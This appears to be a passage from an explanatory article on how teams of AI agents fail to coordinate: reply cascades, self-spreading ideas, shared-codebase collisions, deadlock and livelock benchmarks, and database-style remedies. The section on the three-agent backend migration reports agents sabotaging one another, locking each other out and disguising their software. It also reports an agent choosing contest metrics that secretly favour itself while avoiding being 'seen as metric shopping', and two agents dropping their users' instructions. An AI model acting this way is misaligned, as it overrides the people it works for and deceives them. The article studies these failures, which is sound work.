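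Adding agents raises the gain, just as making each agent more likely to reply does. At a reply probability of 0.2, five agents are below the threshold, six are exactly on it, and seven have a gain of 1.2. A team could cross the threshold by adding two agents to a five-agent channel that had worked for months, without changing a prompt or a model.

The table assumes that agents decide independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. In the extreme case, either all four reply or none do. With a probability of 0.3, the average is still 1.2 replies per message, so the threshold does not change. But 88% of threads now die out, and the other 12% grow in bursts of four. Similar agents would make this kind of runaway less likely in any one thread, and therefore harder to catch in a short test.

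Real reply probabilities also change as a thread goes on. The gain would fall if agents ran out of things to add or saw that someone had already answered, and it could rise if a disagreement stayed unresolved. The calculation is more useful for estimating how close a channel is to the threshold than for predicting how many messages it will produce.

### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured a different sort of branching process, the spread of ideas that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. In their main test of large-scale spread, an agent carrying such an idea exchanges messages with one fresh agent. The software then wipes both agents' contexts, so only their files survive. A separate model judges whether the fresh agent's files now contain both the idea and directions for spreading it. If they do, that agent can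 meet the next fresh one. The researchers fixed the number of meetings per generation because following every new carrier would have meant simulating exponential growth.

If an idea passes on in a fraction p of meetings, it tends to spread once each carrier meets more than 1/p others. The threshold is the same in the chat channel, with readers in place of meetings. For one group of ideas, which told agents to carry out actions such as posting an advert or running an install script, p depended on where the agent had stored the idea. Agents that kept it in a file that their software loads into the prompt at every start passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings per carrier would be enough. Agents that kept it in another file passed it on in 17% of meetings and would need six. When these agents failed to pass it on, it was mostly because they never mentioned it. Since 88% of carriers used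 the file that loads automatically, carriers overall passed the idea on in about half of meetings.

An automated procedure produced the messages behind these rates by altering text over many generations and keeping the variants that spread best, so the rates are weak evidence of how far an ordinary remark would spread. A short warning in the prompt made agents almost immune, and some warned agents persuaded agents carrying the idea to delete it. Agents with coding tasks spread it less, largely because they got distracted and forgot. The same procedure failed to produce a message that spread successfully through posts on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts at spreading but none that was very successful.

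More capable models were not always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the action messages completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

In a second set-up, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with an idea to spread. In one run with Haiku agents, the idea was whale welfare. The team wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. Such ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one teammate, because they often failed to get past that teammate.

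An idea can spread through a closed team only until every agent has adopted it, but the same five agents can keep replying to one another until a budget or a context window runs out. The agents in the whale run still wasted a lot of effort on something other than their task. Measuring progress on the original project would have shown this.

### How often does it happen?

The available counts have different denominators, and none gives the share of runs in which a group of agents talked or passed work around without end.

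The best-known figures come from MAST, a list of fourteen ways in which multi-agent systems fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on the logs of systems such as MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent and AG2, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, to build the list. Six of the systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, but they were not all tested on the same benchmark, so their rates are not directly comparable. Those models are more than two years old, and current agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so the failure rates are out of date.

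A later edition of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 logs. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists its rates, which include 15.7% for repeated steps and 12.4% for agents that were unaware of the conditions for stopping. The rates for all fourteen types of failure add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures that the annotators recorded and exclude runs without a failure. People often misquote the 15.7% as the share of runs that got stuck.

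MAST classes repeated steps and missed endings as problems of system design, not as misalignment between agents. The "over a third" of failures that *CoAgent* cites matches MAST's figure for misalignment, which excludes both. A repeated step may involve only one agent, for example when it runs the same search twice. Stopping too early accounts for 6.2% of failures, half the share for missing the end, but that is common enough that a stricter stopping rule would risk ending more tasks too soon.

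Repetition is not always a fault. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. The paper also gives overall rates of 15.7% and 12.4%, but these match MAST's to the decimal place and appear to be copied from it, so they are not a second measurement.

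The study of open-source projects draws instead on users' complaints. Of 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects, 944 concerned multi-agent problems. The most common type of execution problem was coordination and hand-offs, with 62 reports, which includes delays, duplicated work and lost tasks as well as circular hand-offs. Errors in the order of execution came second, with 40. Endless loops and failures to stop are separate types, and neither can exceed 40 reports, so each makes up at most about 4% of the 944.

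That figure is an upper limit on how often users report loops and a poor measure of how often runs loop, because a user who sees a loop once and restarts the program may never report it. Of the 128 unsolved reports the researchers also examined, 27 involved problems that were hard to reproduce, as one would expect of a failure that depends on timing. The reports were collected in November 2025, so the newest systems are missing.

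Some researchers cause these faults deliberately because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes, many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for in a live system. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) developed a method for injecting faults into groups of agents. According to Meiklejohn, their fifteen fault types include message cycles, message storms and broadcast amplification, which correspond closely to the circular and branching patterns above. They tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Such experiments can measure how well a system copes once messages start to circle, but not how often this happens in normal use, because the experimenter chooses how often to inject the fault.

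Meiklejohn reports that, across the injected faults, systems that pass work straight down a line were extremely vulnerable, while those whose agents go back over their work held up in 79–91% of cases. Work can circulate forever along the path that lets a reviewer send it back, but removing that path to prevent endless loops would also stop reviewers from returning bad work.

Runaway bills are even weaker evidence, because a single agent stuck in a retry loop at a few cents per attempt can spend thousands of dollars before anyone notices. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending, dating from 2023 to 2026, from the public issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks. Khan warns that these cases don't show how common overspending is, because the search covered only cases where it had happened.

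Eleven incidents in the catalogue do involve several agents, but the cause is a race over a shared budget, not a conversation that fails to end. Suppose an agent with $10 left starts five helpers at once. Each helper checks the balance, sees $10 and makes a $4 call, so together they spend $20. When Khan reproduced this with careless code, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent with any of three more careful accounting methods. Two people who sorted the catalogue by mechanism agreed only moderately, so eleven is a rough count.

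## How do agents sharing a codebase or machine undo one another's work?

Agents that write to the same files can destroy one another's finished work, whereas agents that race for a budget waste money but keep whatever their calls produced. Three different failures can look the same from outside, with every agent busy and the project barely moving. In duplicated work, several agents produce the same thing and only one copy survives, which wastes effort but still gets the job done. In a livelock, the job never gets done. In escalation, a kind of runaway feedback, each response is stronger than the one before.

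### Twenty equal agents and one list of tasks

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor tried to get a large group of agents to build one program. At first all the agents had equal status. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and wrote its status into the file. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

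The agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, some failed while holding it, and some wrote to the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. About a month later, Lin put the figure at one to three in *Towards self-driving codebases* and added that more prompting didn't help. The waiting resembles deadlock, except that one agent that forgets to release the lock can hold up all the others even if it isn't waiting for any of them. It isn't livelock, because an agent waiting for a lock isn't acting.

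Cursor then switched to optimistic writes, a scheme used in databases. Any agent could read the shared state at any time, but a write failed if the state had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin reports "work churning for long periods of time without progress".

It is unclear whether the agents were responding to one another, so this may not be livelock, even though that phrase sounds like a definition of it. In a later post, Lin wrote that they were avoiding contention and conflict, which is a kind of response. But neither post describes agents reversing each other's edits during this phase, and a lone agent with a long task list might also pick the easy tasks.

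Cursor's next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks. Each worker took one task and finished it without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers using this design spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code, with few conflicts.

The later post gives a less tidy history, in which one version had to wait for its slowest worker. Another gave planning, supervising and merging to a single agent, which paused at random, did work it should have delegated, and declared the project finished too early. In the final design, a top-level planner writes no code and can delegate parts of the project to sub-planners. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends back one report when it finishes. Cursor dropped the judge. It also dropped an "integrator"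 that checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

The clearest case of agents undoing one another's work came from Cursor, which for a time required the code to be completely correct before every commit. A single typo could then stop the whole group. Workers left their own tasks to attempt the same repair. This began as duplicated work, and Lin describes many agents trampling each other over the same issue.

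Cursor responded by tolerating some errors and cleaning them up in a separate final pass. According to Lin, the error rate then stayed low and steady. In control terms, this is a form of damping, because most agents that notice an error leave it for others to correct.

Both posts are engineering reports without controls. Cursor changed its models, prompts and software over the same few months, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the other two. The posts are good evidence that agents of equal status sharing a lock can slow down severely, but much weaker evidence that the hierarchy of planners and workers fixed the problem.

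### Sixteen fixes for one bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that had no planner. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git forced the second to choose another.

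Claiming tasks worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, presumably because there was then only one task to claim. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

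Judging by the available description, this was mainly duplicated work, because the agents had the same goal and replacing one good fix with another doesn't bring a bug back. It would have been a livelock if the overwriting had kept the kernel from ever compiling. Carlini describes the agents as stuck, but doesn't report how many fixes they overwrote or how long this went on.

The solution was to use GCC, an established compiler that already handles the kernel. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, which narrowed down the location of the fault.

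Suppose 20 of the kernel's files trigger bugs, and each agent gives a random 5% of all the files to the new compiler. Each agent hits one bug on average, and the chance that a given pair of agents hits the same one is about 5%. When they all compiled the whole kernel, they all hit the same bug. Choosing files at random is a form of symmetry breaking. It also makes progress easier to measure, because the number of files the new compiler handles can rise steadily, while "the kernel works" stays false until the very end.

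Near the end of the project, agents unintentionally undid earlier work when their new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests, so that a new commit could not break code that already worked. Cursor had found that strictness brought its agents to a standstill, but its rule made every agent wait for the whole codebase to be correct, whereas Carlini's only required each agent to avoid adding a fault of its own. The number of agents also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

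Carlini's account is also an engineering report without controls. Neither project tested a single agent with the same budget. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could start up to twenty helpers, all working in the same folder. The tasks involved building a whole program or library. On randomly drawn tasks, helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

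The gain was larger on hard tasks, but much of it seems to have had little to do with working in parallel. On one task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests, and a team passed 77%. But a single agent reached 75% after Lyu and colleagues told it to study the original program's behaviour first. Twenty agents cost more than one even if they never collide, so a team's extra cost doesn't by itself show that agents undid each other's work. The results do suggest that when a large group writes a million lines of code, this is weak evidence that using a group was efficient.

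### Avoiding conflict by staying apart

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares models and group sizes more systematically. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents used pull requests to propose merging their code into the main version.

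The agents merged a smaller share of pull requests as the groups grew, and the drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

Abandoned requests are wasted work, but they aren't a livelock, because the main version stays as it was and the agents that opened them moved on. It would have been a livelock if the agents had kept rewriting their requests and colliding again. You can't tell which of the two happened from a count of open requests.

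Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, largely because their agents hardly worked together. Anthropic measured code sharing in each file as the proportion that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score is the average across files, with more weight on files where the agent wrote a larger proportion. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has a sharing score of 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, so its overall score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This weighting prevents an agent from getting a high score by making a few small edits to other agents' files.

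By this measure, the typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent owned nearly all of the code in its files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and sharing was low in absolute terms for every model. Dividing up the files is a reasonable way to prevent conflicts, and it resembles what Cursor's software did with its workers. But it means a high merge rate can come from eighty agents each working alone in the same repository.

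The merge rate was a poor measure of progress for another reason, which is that all the games were bad. They had inscrutable interfaces and didn't run at a playable speed. It made little difference whether the prompt told agents to form their own teams, assigned teams such as art and play-testing, or made one agent chief executive. This counts somewhat against Cursor's explanation that hierarchy was the cure, but the cases differ because Cursor's software kept the workers apart, whereas Anthropic's agents were only told to follow a leader.

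Working in a group did less harm when agents didn't depend on each other's code. In a separate test, 45 agents sharing a forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, a task in which one agent's missed flaw doesn't break another's work. They found about as many flaws per token as agents that searched alone, counting only the parts of the code that both approaches covered.

### Two requests for the same code

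*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on tasks small enough for one agent to do alone, so a pair's results can be compared directly with a single agent's. It has 652 tasks for 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message its partner, and the software then merges the results. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks their reference solutions conflict if a program simply merges them.

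A single GPT-5 agent adding both features succeeded on 48% of the tasks, compared with 28% for two GPT-5 agents. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47% and 26%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the university's own account of the research, quotes a senior author describing this as a loss of nearly half of an agent's capability. Both models are more than a year old.

Letting the agents message each other reduced merge conflicts for most of the five models tested but had little effect on their success rates, which changed by between -1.4 and +1.2 percentage points. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing on what those lines should do. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages, mostly about line numbers, and never confirmed the default value of a setting that one of them was adding.

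Stanford HAI also quotes an exchange in which one agent warns its partner, partly in capital letters, that there will be a merge conflict if the partner adds the first agent's section too. The partner replies that it will add the complete section, including the first agent's part. It did so, and the merged program kept this duplicate, which contained a mistake.

*CooperBench* can't produce a livelock, because the software merges the two agents' code only once and neither agent can react to the result. It measures how often agents collide, which is only the first step of a livelock.

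In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, some of this fall is expected because more features have to work at once. If every feature had the same independent chance of working, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates are lower, so the agents do seem to interfere more as their number grows, but this accounts for only part of the fall.

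More recent models still have the problem. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested agents on pairs of requests from separate users who may not know about each other. In 85 of the 155 tasks, the two requests call for incompatible edits to the same code, although a solution that satisfies both always exists. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 of these tasks. A single agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time, while two agents working at the same time, neither aware of the other, succeeded 16% of the time.

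The failures resemble the dispute over the port number. In 58% of failures on such tasks, across the parallel set-ups, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets. In another condition, where each agent could run the tests used to evaluate its own request, joint success was still only 38%, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests.

Mediratta and colleagues also had agents take turns in one workspace, which allows one agent to undo another's work repeatedly. After a single hand-off, joint success was 54%. Giving each agent a second turn did not significantly improve it (50%) and raised the cost from 1.18 to 1.88 times that of a single agent. On the conflicting tasks, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of hand-offs. The first agent's request worked in the final code in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs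 without one.

When agents could see a history of who changed what, overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, and the share of four-turn runs in which an agent restored overwritten work rose from 15% to 39%. A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that agents with a history often compared the other agent's edit with their own request, judged it a failed attempt and replaced it. Without a history, an agent that found unfamiliar code sometimes treated it as part of the existing program and built on it.

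This is the closest thing to controlled evidence of livelock in a shared codebase. The agents overwrote and restored each other's work, and the extra turns did not produce more successes. But each agent had at most two turns, so nobody knows whether they would have kept undoing each other's work or settled.

Knowing what another agent's user asked for seems to help more than seeing that agent's edit history, which records only what the agent did. When two agents working at the same time could exchange messages and read both users' requests, joint success on the conflicting tasks rose to 56%. In 85% of those conversations, the agents decided who would own the disputed code. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, though agreeing on an owner may simply have been easier in easier tasks. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

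Messages alone helped little, partly because agents often read them too late. Agents read only 21–23% of messages before making their first edit, and they never read about a third. In some runs the agents agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because each left the merging to the other.

Both benchmarks use tasks that their designers chose because agents were likely to collide, so the results don't show how often collisions happen in practice. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by replaying merges of 747 pairs of pull requests that agents had open at the same time in public projects. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. Of these conflicts, 42% involved whole files, such as when one request deleted a file that the other modified.

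Code can merge cleanly and still be broken. This is more dangerous than a conflict that git reports, which someone then has to resolve. Mediratta and colleagues used tasks in which two pieces of code had to work together. In 53% of the failures, the pieces merged without a conflict but didn't match on a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data.

### Three agents migrating one backend

In all of these projects and benchmarks, one version of the code could have satisfied everybody. Anthropic also tested a case where this was impossible, inspired by something it had observed in real use. It told three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, to migrate a backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) from Python to another language. The backend ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. Each agent had a different target language (Rust, Go or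 TypeScript in the episodes Anthropic describes) and didn't know at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model, watching each episode for four hours.

The agents consistently ended up fighting over the machine. The loop could run like this:

1. The Rust agent finishes its version, starts it on the server and stops whatever was running before.
2. The TypeScript agent finds that its own version is down. It treats this as a fault, restarts its version and stops the Rust one.
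3. The Rust agent sees a working program go down for no apparent reason. It restores the program and adds a script that restarts it automatically.
4. The TypeScript agent's next repair fails within seconds. Something is clearly working against it, so it removes the script and restricts access to the server.

Each step an agent takes to repair its own work looks like an attack to the agent on the other side. Protective measures make this worse, because a script that keeps one agent's program running also keeps shutting down the others' programs. According to Anthropic, agents on every model it tested soon assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. They then sabotaged each other more and more aggressively by shutting down programs, cutting off access and disguising their own software.

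This conflict is a livelock because control of the server keeps switching between agents and no migration stays finished. It is also an escalation because each repair has to overcome the protection that the last one added. In the port dispute, by contrast, each edit reversed the previous one and was the same size, which is a loop gain of −1. Escalation can end a livelock, since an agent that has lost all access can't reverse anything.

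Automatic scripts also remove the delay while an agent chooses each step. A script can respond at once, and it keeps running when the agent is busy with something else or has changed its mind. An agreement to stop therefore doesn't hold until someone has found and removed all the scripts.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes, which differ in what they leave for the three users.

| Outcome | How the conflict stands at the end | What the three users can get |
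|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent has locked the others out | One migration at most |
| Passivity | All but one agent have given up | One migration at most |
| Truce | All agents have agreed to stand down or to settle it another way | No migration until a person decides, or one |
| Not settled | The agents are still fighting | Whichever version happens to be running |

About 118 of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached some settlement within two hours.

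The 98% figure includes some episodes with sabotage. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic's chart shows these episodes as ending in the truce. Anthropic notes that Mythos-class models often succeed in locking other agents out before they resolve the conflict, so a more capable agent can make peace but can also win by force sooner.

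The loop broke when an agent changed how it interpreted the others' actions. In the episodes that ended well, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left notes in files or commit messages, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. This is consistent with Mediratta and colleagues' finding that agents clash less once they know what the other user asked for.

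Anthropic suspects that two abilities matter: anticipating how others will react, and knowing when to stop and defer to a person. The experiment can't confirm this because all the agents started unaware of each other. Telling some groups about the conflict at the start would show how much of it came from misunderstanding. The 120 repetitions make the differences between models fairly reliable for this scenario, but it is only one scenario, and all three agents in each episode ran on the same model.

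Agents can settle a conflict peacefully and still leave users without what they asked for. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up their claims to the codebase.

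That ended the livelock, but two of the three agents had abandoned their instructions. Their users wanted Go and TypeScript, perhaps for reasons unrelated to speed, and the agents had negotiated the contest among themselves. Those two users ended up with the same result as if the Rust agent had locked the others out. If all three agents had instead agreed to stop and ask, every migration would be unfinished, but the people whose instructions conflict would get to decide. The contest would still score higher on a monitor that checked only whether the backend was running and had stopped switching languages.

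## Can locks, transactions and voting protocols keep a group moving?

Database engineers have been stopping programs from overwriting one another's data since the 1970s, and most remedies proposed for agents adapt their methods. These methods make some programs wait or start again, which adds little delay when a database program takes milliseconds but a lot when an agent takes twenty minutes.

### Locks, fixed orders and optimistic control

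Databases often use two-phase locking. A program takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and keeps them all until it finishes. Several readers can hold a shared lock at once, but a writer must have the resource to itself. This guarantees serializability, meaning the programs could have produced the same result by running one at a time in some order.

Locking can cause deadlock. Suppose agents A and B both read config.yaml, so each holds a shared lock on it, and then both decide to change it. Each needs an exclusive lock, and neither can get one until the other releases its shared lock. Agents are prone to this because they read widely before they write anything. A database breaks the deadlock by picking one program, undoing its changes and restarting it. Locks can also fail simply because agents forget to release them, as Cursor's agents did.

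Taking locks in a fixed order prevents a circle of waiting. If every agent must take config.yaml before the test server, an agent that holds the server is never waiting for the file. But agents have to know in advance what they will need, and they often find out as they go. An agent that discovers halfway through a test that it must edit the file has to give up the server and begin again. Agents could instead take everything at the start, but they would then hold it longer than necessary and make others wait. A fixed order also doesn't guarantee each agent a turn, so an agent can still starve.

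Cursor next tried optimistic writes, which are based on optimistic concurrency control. This method lets agents work without holding locks. Each agent prepares its changes in private, and the software then checks whether anyone has changed what the agent read. If nobody has, the changes take effect, or "commit". Otherwise the attempt aborts and the agent starts again. Deadlock can't occur because no agent holds anything that another is waiting for, but an agent may have to start again many times.

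### A twenty-minute run that keeps restarting

Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes for a task and must retry if another agent makes a conflicting write during that time. If such writes occur at random, one every 10 minutes on average, each attempt overlaps with an average of two and has an e^−2, or 13.5%, chance of avoiding them all. The agent therefore needs about 7.4 attempts on average, which take almost two and a half hours, and has a 23% chance of being unfinished after ten. With the same rate of conflicting writes, a database program that took 20 milliseconds would succeed on its first attempt 99.997% of the time.

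Repeated aborts under optimistic concurrency control are starvation rather than livelock, because an agent aborts only when another agent has committed something. Long tasks are the most likely to be aborted, so a group may finish its short tasks but never its long ones.

Yang and colleagues raise the option of interrupting an agent as soon as its work becomes invalid. In this example, that cuts the average time from 148 minutes to 64, although the number of attempts stays the same. Committing the work in four pieces of five minutes each would take 33 minutes in total, but other agents could then see and build on a half-finished job. A model that worked twice as fast would need 27 minutes.

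A lock would do even better here. About two other agents would try to write during the 20 minutes and wait an average of 10 minutes each, losing 20 agent-minutes in total, while optimistic control discards about 128 minutes of work. Locks lose this advantage when the agent reads so much that it blocks everyone, or when it doesn't know at the start what it will read.

The amount of wasted work also grows with the number of long-running agents. If ten agents start 20-minute tasks on the same file together, the first to finish commits and the other nine start again. After the next round, eight start again, and so on. The group finishes in 200 minutes, the same as if the agents had taken turns, but uses 55 runs instead of ten.

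Restarts can still become a livelock in two ways. First, if agents abort because of changes that are later withdrawn, two agents could keep cancelling each other without committing anything. Second, agents could keep committing changes that achieve nothing. In the dispute over the port number, every commit would pass the check, because each agent reads the other's change before reversing it.

### Forks, prompts and rounds of messages

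*DPBench* uses the dining philosophers problem to test whether agents can avoid deadlock without a lock manager. At each step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. Holding two forks counts as a meal, after which both forks return to the table. The experimenters ran 20 or 30 games of up to 30 steps per setting. In the standard prompt, they named deadlock and asked the agents to avoid it.

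The table shows how often games with five philosophers ended up counted as deadlocked, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agent | One philosopher acts at a time | All act at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% (0–16) | 25% (11–47) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% (39–78) | 55% (34–74) |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% (11–47) | 70% (48–86) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% (0–11) | 90% (74–97) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% (0–11) | 77% (59–88) |
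| Random moves | 0% (0–11) | 13% (5–30) |

When all the philosophers acted at once, random moves led to fewer deadlocks than any of the models did, though the interval for random moves overlaps GPT-5.2's. This is probably because copies of one model tend to reach for the same side, while five random players seldom all do. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested, and the ranking among those five is too uncertain to matter much.

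The high rates for Claude and Grok in the first column come mostly from games that reached the 30-step limit before everyone had eaten enough, rather than from circular waits. Claude waited in about 36% of its actions in deadlocked games, compared with 11% for Gemini in games that went well. The experimenters describe long standoffs of waiting and failed grabs, which look more like excessive caution than a failure to share.

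They then took Gemini, which had done worst, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change, with all philosophers acting at once | Deadlocked games |
|---|---|
| None | 90% (74–97) |
| Prompt without a stated goal | 100% (84–100) |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% (64–95) |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% (70–97) |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% (70–95) |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16) |
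| Five rounds of messages | 5% (1–24) |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5% (1–24) |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% (0–16) |
| Prompt with a different grabbing order for odd and even seats | 0% (0–16) |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% (4–26) |

One round of messages made no detectable difference, probably because the agents learned that they all had the same plan and, being similar, all changed it in the same way. With more rounds, they can respond to each other's changes and settle on different roles. Three rounds took four to five times as many model calls, and the agents then did what they had announced only 76% of the time, though that was apparently enough.

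The prompts cost almost nothing. The one about predicting neighbours is a weaker test of reasoning than it seems, because it also suggests waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once. The odd-and-even rule produced the most meals of any setting with five philosophers, 0.73 per step, but also the most unequal shares. Its fairness score was 0.41, where 1 means equal shares and 0.40 is what you would get if two of the five ate everything. The rule prevented deadlock but left some philosophers close to starvation. (The prompt without a goal got a perfect fairness score because nobody ate.)

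Deadlock is less likely at a larger table because it requires every fork to be taken while nobody holds two. The deadlock rate for random players also fell, from 13% to zero, so the result for ten philosophers doesn't show that larger groups coordinate better.

*DPBench* measures deadlock but provides little information about livelock. It counts a game as deadlocked the first time the table reaches the blocked state, even though the philosophers could still put their forks down. If all five then released their forks and picked them up again in unison forever, they would be in a livelock, but the game would get the same score as if they had sat still.

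### Repairing a conflict instead of starting again

When an agent restarts, it often throws away work that was mostly still good. *CoAgent* proposes telling the agent what changed and letting it repair the affected part. A language model can often tell, for example, that another agent's new line in a log file is harmless but a changed address is not.

The paper's main example is set in a cluster of machines that runs many services. Agent A must find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B must set up a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service runs. B reads the version before A repairs the service, and A lists the services before B creates the copy. Both agents report success, but the copy runs the faulty version. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started.

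The researchers ran this case under each method. Taking turns took 50.2 seconds, and working without any coordination took 31.8 seconds and gave the wrong result. Under two-phase locking, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds because each was trying to write something the other had read. The software restarted B, and the run took 53.1 seconds. Under optimistic control, B finished, failed the check and started again, and the run took 63.7 seconds. With *CoAgent*, when A repaired the service, B received a notice, changed one field in its copy and finished correctly. The run took 32.8 seconds.

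Notices alone can cause a livelock, and *CoAgent* gives an example. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. Suppose both numbers start at 64 and each agent recalculates whenever the other number changes. Both numbers then fall to 32, 16, 8 and so on, and neither agent finishes. If the agents took turns, the first would set x to 32, the second would set y to 16, and they would be done.

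*CoAgent* avoids this by ranking the agents before they start. Notices go only from a lower rank to a higher one, so the first agent never gets a notice about the second agent's change. The first agent finishes, and the second redoes its calculation once. In a larger group, nothing disturbs an agent once all those ranked below it have finished, so the agents can finish in rank order. This is symmetry breaking, and like a fixed order for locks, it works because influence that runs in only one direction can't form a circle.

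The software also has to keep the agents' writes in rank order. When a write arrives late, the software may have to undo the writes of higher-ranked agents, apply the late one and redo the others. Every tool therefore needs a way to reverse its effects. An agent can't unsend an email, so it has to wait until every lower-ranked agent has finished before sending one. Each tool must also declare what it reads and writes, which an ordinary command line doesn't do. *CoAgent* uses a separate agent to build tools that meet these requirements.

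The main experiment used ten pairs of tasks and ran each pair ten times per method. Uncoordinated agents got the right result in only 13% of runs. Two-phase locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per run and was only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns. Optimistic control produced 0.95 aborts per run, ran at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. *CoAgent* was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of a hundred runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered.

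These results are encouraging but narrow. The researchers built each pair of tasks to conflict and tested only two agents at a time, on one inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. They also wrote the locking and optimistic versions themselves, and capped restarts at five because both can livelock. With two agents, each rank has at most one agent below it, so the tests are weak evidence of how an agent would handle notices from twenty others.

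*CoAgent* guarantees only a result that the agents could have reached by taking turns. In the port dispute, meeting that guarantee would end the livelock but leave one agent's tests failing. *CoAgent* assumes that the agents' tasks are compatible and treats incompatible tasks as a fault in the instructions.

### What a successful commit is worth

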